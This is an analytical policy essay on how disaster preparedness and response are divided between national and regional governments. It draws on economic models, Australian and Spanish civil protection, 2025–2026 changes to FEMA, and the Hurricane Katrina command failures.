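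Suppose that strengthening a state's bridges costs $10 million and prevents expected losses of $30 million, and that the national government covers 75 percent of repairs after a disaster. The work would gain the country $20 million. But if the state pays for it, the state saves only $7.5 million in repairs and ends up $2.5 million worse off, so it leaves the bridges as they are. The national government could correct this by also paying 75 percent of the cost of mitigation, so that the state paid a quarter of the cost and received a quarter of the savings. Cutting recovery aid, as the Trump administration has begun to do, would also strengthen the state's incentive to mitigate, but the state would face a much larger bill if the bridges failed.

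Both calculations leave out a lot, and the omissions do not all point the same way:

- Aid does not bring back the dead, and it rarely covers all private losses or lost tax revenue. Regions therefore have more reason to protect themselves than the four-to-one figure suggests.
- Regions often cannot borrow enough for a large project, even one that would pay for itself.
- The models treat B and L as known. For a catastrophe with no modern precedent, estimates may differ by a factor of ten or more.
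- A region's residents also pay federal taxes, which fund part of any grant the region receives. The matching formula works only if the regional government ignores this.
- Elections do not appear in either model.

*Decentralization and Natural Disasters* (Goodspeed, 2013) surveys economic models of disaster aid, starting with a two-region model that Goodspeed built with Andrew Haughwout. In the model, each region can pay for protection that makes a large loss less likely, and after a disaster the national government moves money from the unharmed region to the harmed one. When one region protects itself, the other becomes less likely to have to pay for its recovery. Neither region takes the other's saving into account, so both invest too little in protection, even if a levee in one region does nothing physically for the other.

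For rare and very costly disasters, the best policy in this model is to promise less than full compensation, so that regions keep a stake in avoiding losses. But the national government will want to compensate them in full after a disaster. Regions expect this and invest even less in mitigation. Wildasin (2008), in *Disaster Policies*, likewise argues that the US government cannot credibly commit not to cover future losses. He proposes requiring states to build up disaster reserves in advance. In his analysis of floods in Louisiana, infrequent major disasters account for most of the losses. A promise to limit compensation would therefore matter most for major disasters, when a government is least likely to keep it.

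Another of Wildasin's models, which Goodspeed describes, casts doubt on the matching grant itself. In this model, workers can move between a coast that suffers disasters and an inland region that does not, and the national government fully compensates the coast after a disaster. The coastal government therefore builds no protection, whatever matching rate it is offered, and only a national requirement to build would work. Real coastal governments do build sea walls, so the result should not be taken literally, but it suggests that a grant of 1 − s may do little if regions also expect a full rescue. *Disasters and Decentralization* argues that some national subsidies for "protective investment" also draw more people into dangerous places, because they are really development subsidies.

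There is more theory than evidence for these effects. An issue brief, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?*, found that raising the average federal grant to disaster victims in a US postal district by $1,000 reduced average demand for insurance there by up to $6,000. This finding concerns households, and state governments may behave differently. Goodspeed reports two studies that found fewer disaster deaths in more decentralised countries, the opposite of what one might expect if regions neglected protection. He cautions that the relationship may not be causal. Regions might also focus on preventing deaths while neglecting property damage, or national rescuers might be keeping deaths down.

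### Do voters reward preparedness?

Moving responsibility to the national government would deal with the spillovers between regions, but national politicians also have to win elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on disasters. They combined federal spending records, disaster damage and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, leaving out Alaska because it does not report votes by county.

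Their measure of relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. For each election, they added up the spending per person over the previous three years. They then removed nationwide swings and compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting differences between counties, such as wealth or party loyalty, would not drive the result.

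Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but preparedness spending had no significant effect on votes. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per additional vote. The gain came entirely from payments to individuals, and voters did not reward relief spent on shared needs such as debris removal.

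The same data suggest that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four-year election cycle and about $15 over time, after discounting and allowing for wear. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to return somewhat less. The estimate also comes from ordinary natural hazards, so it is weak evidence of the return on preparing for a pandemic or a long grid failure.

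Short-sightedness does not seem to explain the result, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters may not notice a project that prevents damage, or may not know how bad a disaster would have been without it. Both problems are worse for catastrophes. A family notices when it receives a relief cheque, but nobody can identify a famine that a good food plan prevented.

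Other evidence is more encouraging. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators underestimate how much the public values preparedness. This is compatible with the voting data if people like preparedness but rarely know which politicians paid for it. Healy and Malhotra themselves describe a California ballot measure of 2006 that raised $4.1 billion for flood control, mostly in the Central Valley. It won 67 percent of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the money. But that was a year after Katrina, and such concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 percent of voters there ranked hurricane protection as the top concern.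 (The later survey counted only first choices, so the real decline was probably smaller.)

A central unit would therefore have a better reason than any region to prepare for catastrophes, but the politicians who fund it might gain no more votes for that spending. If so, creating a national body is not enough, because its budget could shrink in every year without a catastrophe.

### Australia: each level expects the other to lead

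The models assume that someone in each region has at least considered the risk. Good Ancestors Policy found that this was often untrue in Australia. Almost all states and territories had a risk register, but they used different methods. The charity counted 31 different risks across the registers. Only four (bushfire, earthquake, flood and storm) appeared in all of them, and many national risks appeared in none.

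The charity also reported that neither level of government believed it had the lead on large-scale risks. In its documents, the federal government repeated that the states and territories had primary responsibility, while the states and territories assumed that the federal government would handle anything of national or global scale. The national strategy for disaster resilience used the term "shared responsibility" without explaining how to share it in a catastrophe. This may help explain why even New South Wales, which could gain from a national plan while paying for it alone, would not write one. The state could reasonably wait if it thought the plan was a federal job.

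The funding process reinforced this. Applicants to the federal Disaster Ready Fund first needed the support of a state or territory. Good Ancestors found that state officials were reluctant to back projects with nationwide benefits, because those benefits weakened the case that the project would help their own community. No grant in the first round was for a catastrophic hazard, and about half of the money went to bushfire projects. The charity wants the federal government to reserve part of the fund for national-level risks.

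Good Ancestors is an advocacy group, and its account of what officials believed is based on its own dealings with them. The count of risks is easier to check because it comes from documents. The group's estimates of harm deserve the most caution. It divided past deaths by the number of years to estimate that Australia can expect 7.5 deaths a year from bushfires, 16 from floods and about 190 from pandemics. It estimated 156,000 a year from nuclear war, or about 7,000 with a lower probability and some allowance for Australia's remoteness. It called these estimates "the crudest possible sketch", perhaps accurate to an order of magnitude.

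The pandemic figure is the most reliable of the large ones because it uses recorded deaths from COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Even if it were ten times too high, pandemics would still rank above floods. The estimate of 42 deaths a year from volcanic famine is much weaker because it gives Australians a proportional share of the world's deaths after the Tambora eruption of 1815, although Australia now exports a great deal of food. The method is therefore too crude to rank catastrophes precisely, but it still supports national attention to pandemics.

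The charity's main request was a national risk assessment covering all hazards. It cited a 2016 survey in which about 90 percent of 35 countries, nearly all OECD members, had a national assessment. Australia did have PreventionWeb's *National emergency risk assessment guidelines*, which offer a common method for all hazards, intended to make results comparable. The differences between the registers suggest that publishing a common method did not lead the states to use it the same way.

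Australia has since completed a national assessment of climate risks. The Australian Climate Service's *Australia's National Climate Risk Assessment* (2025) covers present and future risks and is meant to fill gaps between state and territory assessments. It recommends using high-resolution local data for local planning where they exist. Mortlock, writing for the insurance broker Aon, notes that the assessment took nearly three years and covers ten priority hazards, including drought, bushfires and coastal flooding. However, it does not meet the charity's request, because a minister cannot use a climate assessment to decide whether the next million dollars should go to bushfires or pandemics.

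The federal government also revised its crisis management framework in September 2024. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) judged the framework largely appropriate for responding to crises and found that the revision improved oversight. Clearer federal roles may reduce confusion about who leads a response, but a response framework does not by itself make anyone responsible for mitigation years before a crisis.

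### Spain: the law fixes the list

Spain has a clearer hierarchy than Australia, with national, regional and municipal plans that fit together. For *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España*, Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal (2021) interviewed senior figures at six bodies in this system: the national civil protection directorate, the armed forces' emergency unit, the regional agencies of Madrid and Andalusia, and the municipal services of Madrid and Seville. The researchers worked at institutes that study global catastrophic risks. Their six interviews covered all three levels of government but cannot represent the whole system.

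Spanish national law lists the risks that need their own plans, including forest fires, floods, earthquakes, volcanoes, nuclear accidents and war. Adding a risk requires a change in the law. Regions may write extra plans, as Andalusia has for coastal pollution and Madrid for pandemics and terrorist attacks, but the researchers found few efforts to anticipate risks outside the legal list. Seville's head of civil protection said that plans had usually followed a catastrophe, although this seemed to be improving.

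Sevilla, García and Aristizábal posted an English summary online, and in a comment on it one of them gave the blunter personal opinion that Spanish civil protection officials cared a great deal about resilience but saw advance planning as nearly useless for risks that do not recur. In this view, the officials wanted to improve their general capacity to respond and had "no patience for hypotheticals". However, the national director told the interviewers that about two thirds of his directorate's effort went into prevention and planning, mostly for the listed risks.

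A fixed list of risks can also lead a region to plan for a rare one. Andalusia was preparing a tsunami plan when the researchers visited, more than 250 years after the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 sent waves to its coast. The region's director said it was doing so partly because the danger was real, but above all because the rules required it. The legal duty meant that the risk had an owner, even though almost no voter would have asked about it. The same rules did not require anyone to plan for a solar storm, which the national director named as a possible threat to the electricity grid.

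### Is general capacity enough?

Spanish officials relied on general capacity partly because nobody can write a plan for every conceivable catastrophe, and the next one may be one that nobody foresaw. Spain's general emergency plan, approved in December 2020, is meant to cover uncertain, high-impact events that have no plan of their own. Seville used its general municipal plan for both a heat wave and COVID-19. Resources are also limited, and an officer of the military emergency unit told Sevilla Molina and colleagues that, without more money, taking on new activities would mean giving up others.

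That last objection is stronger for trained units and stockpiles than for plans. The charity Good Ancestors said that a plan with regular exercises costs under A$1 million a year, while one flood levee can cost well over A$100 million. It gave no source for the plan figure, but if the figure is roughly right, a national government could afford several plans.

COVID-19 also showed that forces built for other emergencies may lack the right skills. The Spanish military unit trains mainly for fires, floods, winter storms and earthquakes. One member of the Sevilla and colleagues team thought that it lacked expertise in pandemics and was still disinfecting buildings after it had become clear that the virus spread through the air. The same person thought that the civil protection system had missed early signs but responded quickly and well once the government ordered it to act. Madrid's municipal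 director said that the city already knew how to react but needed to plan more. One difficulty, he said, had been working out which experts to call, as funeral services, for example, turned out to be essential.

In *Alternative Commonwealth Capabilities for Crisis Response Discussion Paper*, a private citizen's submission to the same Australian consultation, Loughhead argues that a catastrophe often needs different tools, not just more of the usual ones. This seems right for some needs and wrong for others. Transport, shelter, communications and a working chain of decisions are useful in almost any emergency, but some catastrophes also require specific supplies, such as vaccines, spare high-voltage transformers or crops that tolerate cold. A government that starts looking for these only after the event has begun may get them too late for many people. COVID-19 vaccines, for example, arrived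 about a year into the pandemic. General response capacity also does not make a catastrophe less likely, so it cannot replace mitigation.

Organising plans by consequence can reduce their number. Good Ancestors Policy points out that protecting food supplies takes largely the same measures after a big volcanic eruption as after a nuclear war. A plan for a year of poor harvests would cover both, and a plan for three weeks without electricity would cover a solar storm, a cyberattack and sabotage. Regions could keep improving their general capacity, which they need every year. A central unit would look for the few things that are useful only in a catastrophe and take a long time to prepare, because no single region has much reason to pay for them.

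## What happens when a national government hands disaster costs back to the states?

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has been trying to make American states manage and pay for more of their own disasters. The cost-share model gives the idea some support, because a state that bears more of its own losses has more reason to prevent them. The attempt also tests a division of work in which regions handle ordinary disasters and the national body concentrates on the largest. By late October 2026 it was only partly under way. The administration had announced no formal change to the rules on federal aid, but the President was refusing some requests that met FEMA's usual criteria, and FEMA had fewer staff.

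### From executive orders to the October speech

In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up the FEMA Review Council to examine the whole agency. In March he signed another that shifted more responsibility for preparedness to state and local governments, as Smart Cities Dive reported. An executive order cannot amend the Stafford Act, so governors could still request aid as before, but FEMA's mitigation grants were easier to cut.

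Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) is FEMA's largest grant programme for mitigation before a disaster, and it usually pays 75 percent of a project's cost. On 2 April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, cancelled a round of applications and stopped new awards, including those to nearly 700 projects FEMA had already selected. Two days later he announced the end of the programme. FEMA also tried to move more than $4 billion from the programme back into the disaster relief fund.

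Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, and Judge Stearns ruled for them on 11 December (Stearns, 2025, *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*). He relied partly on a statute that forbids any substantial reduction in FEMA's functions, or in its capability to perform them, unless Congress authorises it. He also held that FEMA could not shift the money to relief grants and had withheld sums that Congress required it to offer.

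FEMA was slow to comply, and in March 2026 Stearns ordered it to reverse the termination. According to Smart Cities Dive, he acknowledged that layoffs and a budget freeze had contributed to the delay. CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* reported that FEMA opened applications for $1 billion later that month. The statute protected the programme from the agency's own leaders, but states had been unable to apply for almost a year.

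The Review Council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. By then Congress had its own plan, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans (FEMA) Act, which a House committee had approved by 57 votes to 3 in September 2025. Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) and Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) summarise the two plans, which differ on several points:

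| Subject | Review Council | FEMA Act, as the committee approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding public facilities | A lump sum at the start, set by a formula | Faster grants for each project; governors may choose a lump sum for smaller disasters |
| Major disaster declarations | Higher damage thresholds, to account for inflation | The President must give governors detailed reasons for a decision |
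| Aid to survivors | One payment, for people whose homes are uninhabitable | Wider eligibility, and up to 24 months of help instead of 18 |
| Mitigation | Changes to grants that follow a disaster; no plan for grants made beforehand | Grants made beforehand would follow a formula |

The Act would also take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security and make it an independent agency. Both plans would give states more control over federal money, but the Council's plan would also leave more disasters without federal funding.

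Neither plan has moved quickly. At least half of the Council's recommendations need action by Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026), and the Council wanted to phase them in over two to three years. The FEMA Act had 87 co-sponsors by the end of June 2026 but no companion bill in the Senate. Davidson's *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a full House vote in mid-July.

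The administration can raise the thresholds without Congress, and it has signalled that it will ask more of the states. It fired Hamilton in May 2025 after he said that FEMA should not be eliminated, but the Senate confirmed him as administrator in August 2026. On 20 October he told state emergency managers in Little Rock, Arkansas, to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help. *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026) quotes Politico's report on a recording of his remarks, in which Hamilton said that "every state must have the appropriate financial reserves" to start recovery at once. He expected changes to begin "in the next six months". On 19 November he told a House panel that he hoped to make significant changes, but he gave no details (*FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*, News From The States, 2026).

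### The case for the shift

Some federally funded disasters are small. When FEMA advises the President on aid for rebuilding public facilities, it looks mainly at the eligible cost per resident. In fiscal year 2026 it expected a state to bear $1.94 per resident and a county $4.86. A winter storm in February 2026 cost Delaware about $4 million, or $4.08 per resident. In May the President declared a major disaster in two of the state's three counties, where costs came to about $3.7 million. At the usual 75 percent share, the federal government would pay about $2.8 million of that. A state of nearly a million people could probably have paid that amount itself.

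GAO and FEMA have both concluded that these thresholds are too low. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama and does not support the present administration, says that both parties have long discussed moving more of the cost to the states. Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours market-based policies, expects many of the Council's ideas to reduce federal costs, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). Hamilton's argument is partly that states could act sooner. He told the state officials that they could start clearing and repairing much faster if they did not have to submit a detailed application and wait weeks or months for an answer.

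A higher threshold for federal aid would give states more reason to mitigate, but mainly against small disasters. A state that receives no aid for a minor flood keeps everything it saves by preventing the damage. But once the President approves aid, the federal government pays its share of all eligible costs, including those below the threshold. A state would therefore have no more reason than before to prepare for a disaster certain to exceed the new threshold.

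The Council's lump sum could strengthen states' incentive to prevent damage without reducing aid. Under the present system, FEMA inspects damage site by site and reimburses repairs, so a state that suffers less damage receives less money. The Council would instead base the payment on the hazard and the number of people affected. The National Association of Counties' *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes* calls this a "parametric" grant, meaning that measurable features of the event determine the payment. If the formula ignores actual damage, a state that has strengthened its bridges receives the same sum as one that has not, and it keeps what it saves on repairs. In the earlier example, where $10 million of work prevents $30 million of expected losses, the state would gain $20 million instead of losing $2.5 million.

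Such a formula would be hard to write for a catastrophe. Nobody has good data on what a month without electricity would cost a state, and a formula based on hurricanes might be badly wrong. Some earlier federal awards based on large early estimates ran into delays and cost overruns. If the lump sum proved far too small, Congress would face strong pressure to increase it, and states that expected this would again have less reason to prepare.

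The administration's first big step also went against the incentive argument, which calls for cutting recovery aid while continuing to pay for mitigation. FEMA stopped its main mitigation programme in 2025 and tried to move the money to relief. Fewer disaster declarations could also reduce mitigation funding, because two programmes depend on them. The President can release money from the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program only after a major disaster declaration or a federal grant for fighting a wildfire, and BRIC applicants must have had a major disaster declaration in the previous seven years. Unless FEMA or Congress changes these conditions, a state that handles its disasters without a federal declaration could lose access to federal mitigation money.

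### Which states could take over the work?

States have very different budgets and staff for managing disasters. The Congressional Research Service reports that New Mexico appropriated $390,000 for its emergency management and homeland security agency in fiscal year 2026, while Illinois appropriated $700 million. States organise and fund this work in different ways, so the real gap may be smaller. Wyoming has 22 full-time staff and California has 1,878, or roughly four and five per 100,000 residents respectively. But a staff of 22 cannot include specialists in debris contracts, temporary housing, hospital evacuation and federal accounting, all of which Wyoming would need in a large disaster. In fiscal year 2025, 1,191 of the states' 8,612 full-time posts were vacant, and 16 states reported layoffs or hiring freezes.

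FEMA itself made a similar assessment four days before Hamilton's speech, when it published a report describing state disaster agencies as "typically understaffed and underfunded" (Williams, 2026, *FEMA Chief Tells States*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that federal money pays for most of the recovery even in Florida and Texas. Both states have strong agencies, and supporters of the shift often cite them as able to manage alone.

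Money is a harder problem than staffing. The federal government can borrow after a disaster, but states generally have to balance their operating budgets every year or two, so they must cut other services, raise taxes or draw on reserves. All 50 states have at least one "rainy day fund", though the law may limit its use for disasters. If the federal share of a $1 billion repair bill fell from 75 to 50 percent, the state's share would double from $250 million to $500 million. A pandemic would be worse for state finances than a hurricane because it could reduce tax revenue and raise costs in every state at once.

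In many states, local governments would have to pay. Sixteen states, including Texas and Illinois, require the local governments and other bodies that rebuild public facilities to pay the whole non-federal share of the cost. Only eight states pay all of it themselves.

Some states have begun to prepare. Twenty-eight had their own programmes to help local governments with disaster costs in 2026, and 15 had programmes for individuals. Tennessee created a recovery fund for disasters that do not qualify for federal aid. The governor asked for $100 million and the legislature approved $44.2 million, according to News From The States' *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026). That could cover ten storms like Delaware's but little of the cost of a hurricane like Helene. Other states may have to wait for their legislatures to meet, since Texas, Montana and Nevada hold no regular session in some years.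 Lynn Budd, who runs emergency management in Wyoming and leads the state directors' association, said the change "cannot happen overnight".

The administration plans to address shortages in individual states through "national mutual aid", in which states help one another recover. Under the existing Emergency Management Assistance Compact, a state that borrows crews may use FEMA money to repay the lending state if the President has authorised it. If the President declared fewer disasters, poorer states might hesitate to ask for help they could not pay for. Mutual aid also works least well in a catastrophe, when neighbouring states need their own crews.

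These objections apply mostly to large disasters and are not reasons for the federal government to help Delaware clear snow. Hamilton may have had only smaller disasters in mind, since he did not tell states to expect to handle every disaster alone. But the Council's proposals for lump sums and sliding cost shares would also apply to much larger ones.

Survivors could also lose some aid. An analysis reported in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* (June 2026) concluded that the Council's plan would limit survivors' access to aid and push the burden onto state and local agencies. This is a forecast about proposals that Congress has not adopted, but it is plausible for people whose homes remain habitable. They can currently receive help with needs such as funeral and medical expenses, and a single payment tied to an uninhabitable home might exclude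 them.

### Approvals and denials since 2025

Presidents have always had full discretion over disaster declarations, but their decisions on aid for public facilities used to generally follow FEMA's damage thresholds. The Congressional Research Service finds that since January 2025, a state whose costs exceed the threshold can no longer count on a declaration. States therefore already face a stricter system, although nobody has published its rules. Budd said that governors had received no explanation of why the President refused their requests.

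In March 2026, Politico found that Trump had approved 89 percent of disaster aid requests from Republican-led states and 23 percent of those from Democratic-led states. An Associated Press analysis in July, reported in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026), found that he was taking longer to approve aid and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states.

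The very large difference in approval rates does not by itself establish the motive. Fugate pointed out that many of the rejected requests were for snow, which the administration does not want to fund, and that many snowy northern states have Democratic leaders. He also thought the President was applying a higher threshold to marginal cases without announcing it, and said he had not seen a refusal after a catastrophic disaster. Delaware, a Democratic-led state, received aid for a winter storm, which is weak evidence against both partisanship and a refusal to fund snow as explanations.

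Politico reported that in July 2026 Trump refused aid to four Democratic-led states against the recommendations of his own agencies, which makes a purely technical explanation harder to accept. However, he might have overruled them because he had privately raised the threshold while they still used the old one. A fair test would compare requests involving the same kind of hazard and similar damage per resident. If the gap between the parties remained, politics would be the most likely cause. The detailed reasons that the FEMA Act would require might make such comparisons easier.

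The pattern weakens the incentive argument whatever its cause. A Republican-led state that expects approval nine times out of ten has little new reason to invest in mitigation. A Democratic-led state has more reason, but it cannot easily plan its reserves without knowing which disasters it will have to pay for. Eric Holdeman, a former emergency management director in Washington State, doubts that any limit would last and predicts that presidents will ignore the policy when it suits them politically. Economists such as Wildasin expect the same of governments after major disasters.

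### Would FEMA still be ready for a catastrophe?

FEMA has lost capacity. GAO found that recent staff reductions had worsened long-standing shortages. E&E News' *Trump appointee raised alarm about FEMA’s ‘increased operational risk’* reports that FEMA's communications chief, a political appointee, warned colleagues in a series of memos in January and February 2026 that "workforce strain" and a growing number of disasters had put the agency at "increased risk". Fugate says that by September the agency was filling posts again and restoring programmes.

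These losses came from deliberate staff cuts, before the states had formally taken over any of FEMA's work. They are little evidence for a separate worry, that a national body could lose its skill if it dealt only with catastrophes. People get better at work they do often, and officials cooperate more easily with people they already know. FEMA's ten regional offices now deal with state officials over dozens of disasters a year. If the states handled nearly all of these alone, FEMA staff and state officials might first work together during a catastrophe.

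How serious this would be depends on what FEMA does in the disasters it gives up. After a snowstorm like Delaware's, it mostly checks and reimburses costs, which gives staff practice in grant accounting but not in tasks such as feeding a city without power. FEMA could probably stop doing this with little loss of operational skill. Responding to a tornado that requires search teams, emergency shelter and a joint command post is much better preparation. A threshold based only on cost per resident does not distinguish between the two kinds of event, so it could also exclude FEMA from disasters that provide useful practice.

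Fewer small cases could also leave FEMA better prepared, since its staff would have more time to train and would be less likely to be deployed elsewhere when a catastrophe began. In 2017 the agency ran out of qualified people because too many disasters happened at once. But this benefit depends on keeping the staff after their routine work has gone. The Council wants to reduce their number, and an agency that rarely pays for relief may find it hard to defend its budget, because voters reward relief but hardly notice preparedness.

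States would gain practice from running more of their own recoveries, but some would gain far more than others. From 2015 to 2025 California had 35 major disaster declarations, while Delaware, Indiana and Nevada had four each. California can keep experienced recovery staff permanently busy. In Nevada, someone who learned the work in one disaster may have left before the next, and FEMA is one of the few places where a small state can find that experience. A higher threshold for declarations would probably make small states' contact with FEMA even rarer.

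FEMA can help with a disaster without paying for it. It has sometimes helped without a Stafford Act declaration, and it could join state exercises or send a few people to work under state command in a moderate flood. The states would bear the cost, and both sides would still get some practice. This option is untested and would need states that wanted federal officials involved.

States' willingness to cooperate with FEMA may be harder to restore than the agency's staff. FEMA has told states that they must comply with the President's voting and immigration policies to qualify for some homeland security grants, and a coalition of states and municipalities has sued. After Hamilton's October speech, the office of Illinois Governor JB Pritzker accused Trump of having "weaponized and weakened FEMA". A US central unit can only persuade or pay state officials, so it would be much less effective if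 governors believed that help depended on their party.

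## Should the national body command or coordinate in a catastrophe?

Even if the states handled ordinary disasters and FEMA handled only catastrophes, governments would still have to decide whether FEMA should give orders to state and local officials or only coordinate with them. Constitutions often rule out command, but legislatures can amend them, so it matters whether command would work.

### How incident command works

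Fire, police and rescue services in Australia and the United States use versions of a method called incident command. Eburn and Gissing describe the Australian version, in which legislation or an emergency plan names a lead agency for each type of hazard. That agency provides a single incident controller, who sets the objectives and assigns tasks to all the other agencies. Crews who have never met can work together quickly because they have learned the same structure. The royal commission on Victoria's 2009 bushfires said the system let Australian fire managers work effectively with colleagues from New Zealand, the United States and Canada.

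The Australian fire services define an incident as an event that calls for human intervention and has four other features: a definite area, a definite duration, an end that people can define, and one person with the authority to decide how to bring it to an end. A catastrophe also calls for intervention, but it may have none of the other four. Applied to a bushfire and two catastrophes, they look roughly like this:

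| Feature | Bushfire | Severe pandemic | Grid failure lasting weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite area | Yes | No, it spreads across borders | Yes, but possibly most of the country |
| Definite duration | Usually days or weeks | No, it may return in waves | Unknown at first |
| Definable end | The fire is out | People disagree about it | Power is back, though other harm may continue |
| One person in control | The incident controller | Nobody | Nobody, since companies repair the grid while governments look after hospitals and water |

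According to research that Eburn and Gissing cite, incident command works best when its users already belong to one community, the demands are routine for them and few new groups emerge. The response to Hurricane Katrina was very different, involving some 535 organisations, including charities and companies that did not answer to any government controller.

Catastrophes contain many ordinary incidents. The evacuation of a single hospital, for example, has a site, an end and someone in charge, so incident command suits it well. The disagreement is about the level above, where someone has to connect hundreds of these operations.

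### Local decisions with central support

Eburn and Gissing recommend that, at that level, people close to the event make the decisions, with support from a national centre. The centre would share information, move resources between regions and relax national rules that get in the way, but it would not override local decision-makers. They wrote the review for Australia's National Emergency Management Agency.

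Their argument draws on several decades of disaster research. Quarantelli doubted that command-and-control worked well and wanted leaders to ask more often than they ordered. The sociologists Russell Dynes and Kathleen Tierney argued that command models are based on the false assumption that people in a disaster will be helpless and chaotic. Most people in fact help one another, often in groups based on existing ties. After the Christchurch earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, for example, a volunteer "Student Army" of about 10,000 organised itself through Facebook.

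Crisis management scholar Arjen Boin and his colleagues add that coordination can arise without a plan or a coordinator, because responders want to work together. Boin and others argue that officials at the centre lack knowledge that exists only locally, especially in the first hours. Waiting for the centre can also waste time. In 2018 officials in Hawaii sent a false warning of a missile attack, then delayed the correction because they believed they needed FEMA's approval.

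For their literature review, Eburn and Gissing searched Google Scholar and two general search engines in late 2023, added works the agency suggested, and drew out common principles. They did not compare commanded responses with coordinated ones, so the review does not test its recommendation. Many of their examples are well-known failures, and a central command that worked well would probably attract fewer inquiries.

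Most of the research concerns hurricanes, earthquakes and other sudden events, in which local people can see the damage and begin rescue work. The case for local decisions is weaker in a pandemic, because nobody in a single town can see how an infection is spreading across the country. It is also weaker in a grid failure, because the engineers who run the network know more than local officials about which lines to restore first.

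### Hurricane Katrina: what went wrong in Washington

Both supporters and critics of central command draw lessons from Hurricane Katrina, which reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. It killed more than 1,500 people and left tens of thousands without essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

The federal government had good warning of Hurricane Katrina. Planners in an earlier FEMA exercise, Hurricane Pam, had predicted that a major hurricane would flood three quarters of New Orleans and kill 60,000 people. Two days before landfall, the National Weather Service forecast that Katrina would strike the city as a category 4 or 5 storm. Engineers had designed the levees for roughly a category 3.

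Under the National Response Plan, the federal plan in force at the time, four decisions belonged to Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security. He could:

- declare an incident of national significance;
- convene senior officials from the main federal agencies to plan several days ahead;
- appoint a principal federal official to coordinate the federal response on the ground;
- invoke the plan's catastrophic annex, which would tell federal staff to send help without waiting for requests.

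*A Failure of Initiative*, the House report on Hurricane Katrina, concluded that Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff made critical response decisions late, ineffectively or not at all. He convened the Interagency Incident Management Group about 36 hours after landfall, although White House officials had pressed for it before the storm, and he never invoked the National Response Plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex.

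The federal government was also slow to act on what it knew. On Monday evening Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA official, flew over New Orleans, saw a broken levee and phoned Michael Brown, the head of FEMA. A written report of what Bahamonde had seen reached the White House shortly after midnight. Officials there did not treat the breach as confirmed until after 6 a.m., partly because an earlier report from the Army Corps of Engineers had not confirmed it. The President's deputy homeland security adviser later said confirmation would not have changed anything they did.

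The House committee disagreed. Water stops spilling over an intact levee when the storm surge falls, but a breach can fill a city and force people to leave. No federal official asked for buses until Tuesday, when FEMA's deputy coordinator at the Superdome saw the water reaching the stadium, where people were sheltering. Buses arrived in large numbers only on Thursday.

Chertoff named Brown principal federal official on Tuesday evening, although Brown had not taken the required training. Chertoff thought of him as a "battlefield commander", but the plan gave the principal federal official no power to direct state officials or other federal ones. Each affected state had a federal coordinating officer, who held the legal authority over federal agencies and money. Coast Guard admiral Thad Allen soon replaced Brown, but the department took almost two weeks to recognise that Allen lacked this authority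 too and make him coordinating officer for three states. PBS (2006) reports that investigators found "multiple chains of command" and confusion about who should be told of requests.

Much of the delay came from waiting for requests. *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the full Senate report, defends the request system for ordinary emergencies because states can order evacuations and seize property, and local officials answer to the area's voters. But FEMA traditionally expected a state to request each type of help as well as the initial declaration. According to the House committee, state and local officials in Louisiana asked for specific supplies on conference calls and never received them, because FEMA staff assumed written requests would follow.

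According to the Jackson Free Press, the Senate inquiry also criticised New Orleans for neglecting for years to prepare for large emergencies. The House report's sharpest criticism of Chertoff's delay comes from a Louisiana official, who had an interest in shifting blame to Washington, although the recorded dates support him.

### More central power, or less?

After Hurricane Katrina, the White House concluded that the federal government needed much more capacity at the centre. *Transforming National Preparedness*, a chapter of its inquiry, recommends the national security system as a model, with deliberate planning against assessed threats and "unity of command from the President down to the commander in the field". It also proposes a new National Operations Center to combine the work of three existing groups, and stronger headquarters and regional offices for the Department of Homeland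 Security.

Other researchers drew the opposite lesson. Louise Comfort thought the department's top-down control was unsuited to such a fast-changing situation. William Waugh and Gregory Streib argued that centralised decisions and strict procedures had delayed aid and complicated communication between levels of government. Eburn and Gissing cite both works in arguing for local decisions.

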